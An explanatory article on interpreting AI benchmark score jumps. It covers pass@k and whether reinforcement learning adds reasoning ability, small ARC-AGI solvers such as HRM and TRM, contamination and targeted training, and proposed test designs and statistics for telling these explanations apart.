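Nobody knows *p* exactly, so testers collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of *k* would include one of them:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 256 attempts are right, pass@128 is 75%.

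Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 45%. But the trained model can't average more than 50% with any number of attempts, and the base model passes 50% at 14 attempts.

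*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion weights with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

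| Qwen2.5-7B | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's score on a first attempt, but the model could solve fewer problems overall. Given many attempts at the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more frequent but does not create it.

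Some of the base model's successes were probably lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The researchers checked the working on the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound solution for five of six, so luck is not the main explanation. Memorization may also have helped, since Qwen2.5 could recite problems from MATH-500, another of the tests.

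The narrowing also did not occur with every reinforcement learning algorithm the team tried. With one of the six, Reinforce++, the trained model scored about half a point higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems. That lead is too small to show new ability, but it suggests that the losses depend on the method and on how long training continues.

Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This version scored higher than the original however many attempts the models were allowed. Both models have the same architecture, so the architecture allows higher scores than the original model reached. Any limit the researchers found is therefore a limit of reinforcement learning as they applied it.

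### Longer training and harder tasks

Other researchers soon reported that reinforcement learning could produce abilities beyond those of the starting model. For *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the new abilities appeared on tasks where the starting model did badly, such as puzzles laid out in letters on a grid. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

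*RL Grokking Recipe* gives a starker example, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building machines that sort strings of symbols. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. The test had 100 puzzles, so the starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, and its success rate was very probably below one in 4,000.

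In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. A small transformer first learned rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing *dff* with *b*. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary method needed more than 256 tokens.

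The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, where the rules turned *ae* into *c* and then *bc* into *a*, it went straight from *bae* to *a*. Nobody had shown it these shortcuts or rewarded them directly. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits.

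They also trained a copy of the small transformer to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then levelled off, because successful attempts can contain invalid steps, and the copy learned those too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

However, the hardest problems were hard only because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved them using the longer method. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a new method, but it doesn't show that the network became able to solve a new kind of problem.

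### The dispute in late 2026

One reason the two sides disagree is that pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that solves a problem one time in eight is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's approach less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. They followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times in a row. The model learned to solve some of these early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

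When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight practice attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised it from 53% to 63% on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's. So the method was good at preventing losses, but there is little evidence that it added much. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems on rare attempts, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

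Results from the following months are still mixed. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after standard reinforcement learning, the model lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that the base model could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but a teacher helped them with problems near or beyond their limit. The method is therefore partly imitation, which both sides accept can add abilities.

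*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model failed before training and solved afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is unsurprising because it already got them right 23.5% of the time. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning the expected answer format, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, a modest gain in reasoning. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changes a model's final choice of words but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

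These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. On familiar mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. New abilities appear most clearly on tasks that the starting model almost never solves, usually after long or carefully staged training.

The line between bringing out an ability and adding one is also blurred. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so even a very weak one would produce the right answer eventually. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model solves the problem 82% of the time. Training has then made the problem solvable in practice by making the model more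 reliable at steps it could already do.

If training only brings out what a base model could already do, a jump in scores shows that earlier tests understated what the architecture could do. Testers could have predicted the jump by giving the older model many attempts, much as Greenblatt did when he had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each ARC puzzle. If training adds ability, the jump shows what the architecture can learn, and testers could not have discovered this by sampling the older model, however many attempts they gave it. In both cases the architecture stayed the same, so it was not what kept the earlier scores low.

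Under the first possibility, gains from reinforcement learning should run out once a model's first attempt is about as good as its base model's best of several hundred, and further progress would need better pretraining. Yue and colleagues found that all six algorithms were still more than 40 points short of that level. Under the second possibility, there is no such ceiling. Outsiders can't tell which applies to Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the companies don't release the base models.

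### A new design and an old one in the same training

The opposite experiment keeps the training and changes the network. In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which it described as brain-inspired. HRM has only 27 million weights, and Sapient reported that it solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. One module handles slow planning, another handles fast, detailed work, and both update a shared internal state. The network then predicts the whole output grid and either stops or feeds its prediction back in for another round.

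ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested whether HRM's score was due to its new architecture, as many people believed. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, and it matched HRM when both networks had only one round. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

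The refinement loop made a much bigger difference. One extra round added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score on the public puzzles. The loop helped mainly during training. A network trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both answered in a single round.

ARC Prize also found that HRM learned mostly from the puzzles on the test itself. HRM trains on the demonstration pairs from those puzzles, but not on the answers to the new grids it must solve. When ARC Prize removed all 560 other puzzles from the training data, HRM's score fell only from 41% to 31%. When HRM answers, it sees the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the demonstrations, so it can't attempt a puzzle it has not trained on. A language model reads the demonstrations and answers without changing its weights, so the same score means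 something different for each system.

The experiment shows that the two-module hierarchy adds little, but architecture could still matter, because the loop is arguably part of the architecture too. A transformer that feeds its output back through the same layers is a kind of looped transformer. *Fortune* attributed this design to part of GPT-6 Astra.

### How small a solver can be

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the loop without the hierarchy. A single small network updates its internal state several times, uses that state to revise its answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. According to Chollet and colleagues, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with seven million weights.

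Small networks can still need a lot of training. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025), training TRM took about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each. The time limit in that year's ARC competition allowed only a hundredth as many examples.

An ordinary transformer did as well without recursion. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score fell to 24% when it encoded each cell's position along a single line instead of in three dimensions. Removing the learned label for each puzzle had the same effect. Each of these ways of representing the puzzles therefore added about 20 points, compared with about five for HRM's hierarchy, although the two figures come from different training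 setups.

The post also disputes TRM's size. It counts more than 100 million additional weights in TRM's table of puzzle labels and suggests calling it a model with seven million *active* weights.

Much of these networks' performance comes from training on a puzzle's own demonstrations. A model with 50 million weights from *arc tiny transformer models*, a collection released on Hugging Face, solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a single direct answer. It solved 47.75% when it was also trained on each puzzle's demonstrations and given two answers, selected from 128 candidates.

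GPT-4o had also scored 9% on those puzzles. Since far smaller transformers can learn to solve nearly half of them, GPT-4o's low score can't reflect a limit of transformers in general. It may partly reflect the difference between training on examples and only reading them.

Liao and Gu, in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, asked whether compressing data could produce intelligent behaviour by itself. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 weights, which are reset to random values for every puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting both the information stored in the network and the corrections needed to reproduce the grids exactly. A network that captures the rule needs few corrections, and the same rule fills in the missing grid. According to Chollet and colleagues, CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each. It trains only on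 the puzzle it is solving, so leaked answers can't explain its score.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, with help from hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), at about $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this is on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, but those scores came from hidden puzzles, so the comparison may make AlexNot look better than it is.

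Everyone can see the scores on the competition's public leaderboard, but in 2025 Chollet and colleagues used semi-private puzzles for it and kept the private set for the final ranking. AlexNot combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score, but the winning score came from the private set, so we can't credit AlexNot with the whole difference. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

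| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | Hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 41% | – | 32% (version 1), 2% (version 2) |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% | – |
| Eight-layer transformer | – | 44% | 7% | – |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | – | – |
| AlexNot | none | – | 13.33% | 31.53% with NVARC (version 2) |
| 2026 entry | 76 million | – | – | 35.69% (version 2) |

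Looped and ordinary networks thus reached similar scores on ARC-AGI-1, so we can't infer much about a particular architecture from success at that level. ARC-AGI-2 has been much harder for all of them, and their best scores there are far below those of the 2026 competition winner and GPT-6.2, which both passed 90%.

The 2025 competition offers a rough comparison between better data and a new architecture. NVARC built on the previous year's winning system, from a team called the ARChitects, and added a large amount of artificial training data. The ARChitects switched to a masked-diffusion model, which fills in and revises parts of the grid instead of writing it from start to finish. NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set, while the ARChitects, who made the bigger change of architecture, scored 16.53%. Data was not the only difference, because NVARC also included components based on TRM.

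### What the leading models are made of

Outsiders can't run such comparisons on commercial models, and they often don't know whether two successive models share an architecture. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and the design, the word "transformer" now covers a wide range of designs.

Many large models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for any one token. This lets a model store more without a proportional increase in computation. The number of layers is still fixed, so the theorems about a single forward pass still apply.

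Developers have also changed attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. With sparse attention, each position uses only a selection of the earlier ones. Hybrid models replace many attention layers with recurrent ones, as Alibaba did in three of every four layers of Qwen3-Next in 2025. In theory, replacing layers matters more, because some recurrent layers can track shuffled objects in a way that a one-pass transformer probably can't.

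In September 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of its V3.1-Terminus model with V3.2-Exp, the same model with sparse attention added. It deliberately kept the training of the two closely matched. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 88.4% to 89.3%, while the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 80.7% to 79.9%. The new design reduced the computation needed to process long texts but produced no jump in reasoning scores.

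Closed developers disclose much less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Google has described its Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers without giving their size, and Anthropic has said very little about the design of its Claude models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are mixture-of-experts transformers that alternate between full attention and attention to nearby text. That was the design of one OpenAI product line a year before Astra, and Astra may be built quite differently.

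If Astra loops some of its layers, the new design could explain part of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. But Anthropic and Google reached similar scores with the provider adapter within about ten weeks. Either all three companies had adopted a similar new design, or the design wasn't needed to reach those scores. The companies haven't disclosed enough to tell which.

Open-weight models avoid this uncertainty. Frieder's competition entry, which did well on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with sparse attention. To fit it on the contest's hardware, Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the rest at three bits per weight. The entry's scores also depended on running programs, but the entry shows that doing well on both tests doesn't require a secret architecture.

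## Tests that would separate the explanations

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can run tests for which the rival explanations predict different scores. The table shows the lead each explanation predicts for the new model over the old one in five further comparisons, assuming that explanation is the only cause of the jump.

| Explanation | Same questions, new wording and numbers | Hidden questions of a new kind | Unrelated tests | Old model also gets the new harness | Equal compute |
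|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | lead stays | mostly stays | lead appears there too | stays | stays |
| Better harness | stays | stays if the harness is general | no lead in their usual software | disappears | stays, unless the harness works by spending more |
| More test-time compute | stays | partly stays | lead where longer working helps | stays | disappears |
| Exact contamination | disappears | disappears | no lead | stays | stays |
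| Soft contamination | mostly stays | disappears | no lead | stays | stays |
| Targeted training | stays | shrinks | lead only on similar tests | stays | stays |
| Steep scoring | stays | stays if the scoring is as steep | much smaller lead | stays | stays |

Changing the wording and numbers in test questions exposes memorised answers and little else. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation as near-exact recall that survives only small changes to the text. They separate this from what they call comprehension, where learned associations still produce the right answer after a paraphrase. A model can therefore pass a reworded test by using such associations, without reasoning.

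Soft contamination and targeted training predict almost the same results on all of these tests, so telling them apart usually requires the training data. Headroom and targeted training predict different results only on new kinds of question and on unrelated tests. Even there the predictions differ only in degree, because broad practice may carry over to new kinds of question and a real ability may be too narrow to affect scores on most other tests.

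Testers should also choose the unrelated tests before they see any results. In July OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its low ARC-AGI-3 score, had beaten Pokémon FireRed and a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But OpenAI picked these successes itself, and Sol played the games in different software.

A new architecture would give the same results as headroom in all five columns, so these comparisons can't tell the two apart.

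### How far a result should move anyone

An observation favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more probable under that explanation. The likelihood ratio measures this. For headroom and targeted training,

new odds = old odds × P(result | headroom) / P(result | targeted training)

Suppose testers try both models on hidden games of a new kind, and the new model keeps at least half its lead. With invented numbers, say this result had a 60% chance if headroom caused the jump and a 15% chance if targeted training did. The result is then four times as likely under headroom, so someone who began with even odds should now favour headroom by four to one, or 80%. A sceptic who began at 10% should move from odds of one to nine to odds of four to nine, or about 31%.

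The test is informative because its result could have raised or lowered the estimate. If the new model had lost more than half its lead, the ratio would have been 40/85, or about 0.47, and a person who started at even odds would have dropped to 32%.

The jump on the original test may not help separate the explanations. If both gave it a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the jump is no reason to shift confidence from one to the other. ARC-AGI-3 was a similar case, since people who expected rapid general progress and people who expected companies to train for the benchmark could both predict that scores would soon be high.

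The evidence from several results can be multiplied only if each result adds something new. Two hidden test sets by the same designers may share weaknesses, so a second success would strengthen the evidence by much less than another factor of four.

### Comparing a known test with an unseen one

Several causes can contribute to a jump in scores, and difference-in-differences can estimate how much of the jump comes from developers already knowing the test. Testers give the models from before and after the jump both the known test and a matched test that developers have never seen. They then subtract the gain on the unseen test from the gain on the known one.

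| | Known test | Matched unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 28% |
| New model | 80% | 60% |
| Gain | 50 points | 32 points |

The gain on the known test is 50 − 32 = 18 points larger, and leaked answers are the most likely explanation for the difference. Headroom, a better harness or targeted training could explain the other 32 points, because each would raise both scores.

Difference-in-differences can miss practice effects. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the MuSR questions, the model improved about equally on both halves, so the method would have attributed almost none of the gain to the copies. It also measures only the change in contamination, so it misses any leak that helped the old and new models equally.

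The calculation assumes that the two tests are equally hard, so both scores would have risen by the same amount without leaks. Going from 30% to 80% multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 9.3. The same improvement would take a model from 28% to 78% on the unseen test, so a score of 60% suggests that something is wrong. But if the unseen test were much harder and the old model had scored only 5% on it, the same improvement would raise that score to 33%, and the gains would differ by 22 points even without leaks.

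Testers can check the assumption that the two tests are equally hard by giving both to people and to several models that finished training before the known test appeared. Each group should score about the same on both. The spread of difficulty should also match, because scores rise more steeply when all the questions are similarly hard. The safest method is to write all the questions together and choose at random which to publish, so that the tests differ only by chance.

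Chance can still matter a lot. With 100 questions in each test, the 18-point estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, if we treat the four scores as independent. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about nine. The hidden sets for the three ARC tests have contained 55 to 120 puzzles or games.

A larger gain on ARC-AGI-3's public games than on its hidden ones would not be a sign of leaked answers, because the two sets were designed to contain different kinds of games.

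### A practical order of work

Before the company releases its model, critics should write down the limit they believe in and the result that would refute it. The claim should specify the architecture, the tools, the budget and the score, such as "no transformer without a code interpreter will pass 50% on this hidden set for under $20,000". "Language models can't innovate" is too vague. Both sides should also record how likely they think each result is, since the likelihood ratio depends on those judgements. This takes almost no effort, but people who make vague claims have little to gain by making them precise.

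Organisers can also say in advance what a success would not prove. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI). So when it declined to call Astra an AGI in September, it was following a position it had already stated.

The organisers then build two hidden sets, one matched to the public questions and one deliberately different. Paying ten people to try an ARC-AGI-3 game costs only about $130 before bonuses. Designing the games is a bigger obstacle, and the ARC Prize Foundation found that coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them. Hidden sets also become less reliable with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers.

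Next, the organisers run the old and new models in both harnesses, with the same prompts. The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness, well behind Claude Fable 5.2, but led with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with the adapter. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to compare models, so the test also has to be hard enough that models score well below the maximum in the better harness.

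ARC Prize has said it will report results from both harnesses. The results mainly missing are for older models, such as an adapter run for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filling that gap could be expensive, since Astra's runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each. The comparison is best run while both the old and new models are available, because companies eventually withdraw old ones.

The organisers also need to hold computation and the number of attempts constant. Zeng and colleagues report 95.35% for Sol on the public games, but they reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. This can raise the average even if the higher setting doesn't help. If a game were equally likely to score 20 or 60 on each run, a single run would average 40, but the better of two would average 50.

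Organisers can easily hold computation constant when they control the hardware. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entry, for example, ran for nine hours on one graphics card. For commercial models, testers usually see only a price and an effort setting, and neither reliably measures computation. In the standard harness, Astra's run with reasoning off cost nearly twice as much as its run at maximum effort but scored far lower. The maximum-effort run may have cost less because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one.

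A strict cap can also create the limit that testers are looking for. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a fixed number of reasoning steps rules out any search that must grow with the problem's difficulty. It's better to run both models at several budgets and compare the curves.

The developer then discloses the training data or lets someone audit it. Even a short statement like OpenAI's about o3 would help if it included whether the company had trained on games of this type, and on how many. Companies may stay silent to protect trade secrets or avoid copyright claims, but an independent auditor could inspect the data confidentially.

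Competition organisers can enforce some disclosure. ARC Prize requires participants to publish their solutions before they receive official private scores, and their programs have no internet access during scoring. The general rules also require open licences for other people's code and methods that participants use, but they don't mention the training data behind a borrowed model such as the one Frieder used.

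The last and most informative step is to retrain the model without the suspect data. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, and repeating all of pretraining would be extremely expensive. A cheaper version would start from the same base model and repeat only the reinforcement learning, without the practice games. This would work only if the base model had not already learned from similar games. Outside researchers can run the full experiment on small open models, though the results may not hold for larger ones.

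Retraining could also show how much of the new model's lead comes from its architecture, which the table can't show. The developer would train the old architecture on the new data, with the same amount of computation, and see how much of the lead remained. If that is too expensive, anyone with the weights of both models can at least give them the same training on practice problems before testing them.

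### Checking what a benchmark measures

Nwadike and colleagues would look beyond final scores and grade a model's working for validity (whether each step follows) and faithfulness (whether the written steps are the ones that led to the answer). They also separate questions that need reasoning from those that don't. One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" can't work it out, so the question tests recall. A question from LogiQA, a set of logic problems, asks for the flaw in an argument about preschool education, which requires comparing several possible objections.

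Sorting questions this way would show whether a reasoning test mostly measures knowledge. But the right category for a question also depends on the model, because a problem that requires reasoning at first can become routine after enough practice.

Grading the working could catch a model that writes irrelevant steps and then states a memorised answer. It would be much less useful for detecting targeted training, since a well-practised model may produce sound working. Outsiders also need access to the working to grade it, and ARC Prize does not see Astra's private reasoning.

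Song and colleagues propose attaching a level of confidence to each score. They define it by the gap between a model's benchmark score and the score it would get on an ideal, uncontaminated version of the test. Nobody can observe the ideal score, but a matched test that the model hasn't seen would give an estimate.

Song and colleagues' noise audit doesn't require new questions, but combining several damaged copies of a question might help a clean model too. Their derivation allows for this effect but assumes it is small. If it isn't, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the audit provides little evidence.

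### What ARC-AGI-4 could tell apart

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not only known ones. ARC-AGI-3's games have predictable rules and fixed goals. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Case and Danger, who have sketched a version of AlexNot for ARC-AGI-4, also describe the benchmark as a test of open-ended innovation. These descriptions leave open the format and scoring, which will affect what the results can show.

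Leaked answers should be the easiest explanation to rule out, because an idea that nobody has had can't be in the training data. But it is hard to confirm that an idea is new, because the organisers may not recognise one that has already appeared in an obscure paper.

Targeted training will be harder to rule out. If a program can score the inventions, a company can train its model on generated tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes happened with the first two ARC tests. Using human judges would make such training slower and more expensive, but then a jump in scores might come from generous or inconsistent marking.

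The organisers will also have to separate invention from exhaustive search. Faisal says they think leading AI systems can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. A harness that proposes and checks a million candidates might find a good idea without the model being any more inventive. Limiting the number of candidates would help, especially if the organisers also ran older models under the same limit. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar by penalising extra actions.

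What a high score on ARC-AGI-4 means will depend on how ambitious the tasks are. If the organisers again require that ordinary people can finish every task, the benchmark will probably test modest inventions, and a model could do well without making a major discovery. ARC Prize claims on its website that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The proof of VP ≠ VNP might already count against that claim, though a defender could reply that people had posed the problem. Unless the organisers define innovation before the scores arrive, both sides will be able to keep their positions.

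A benchmark's scores at launch may be the most informative, because models that finished training before the format became public can't have practised for it specifically. To keep this advantage, the organisers could hold back several task formats and introduce one with each major model release, testing the previous model on it as well.
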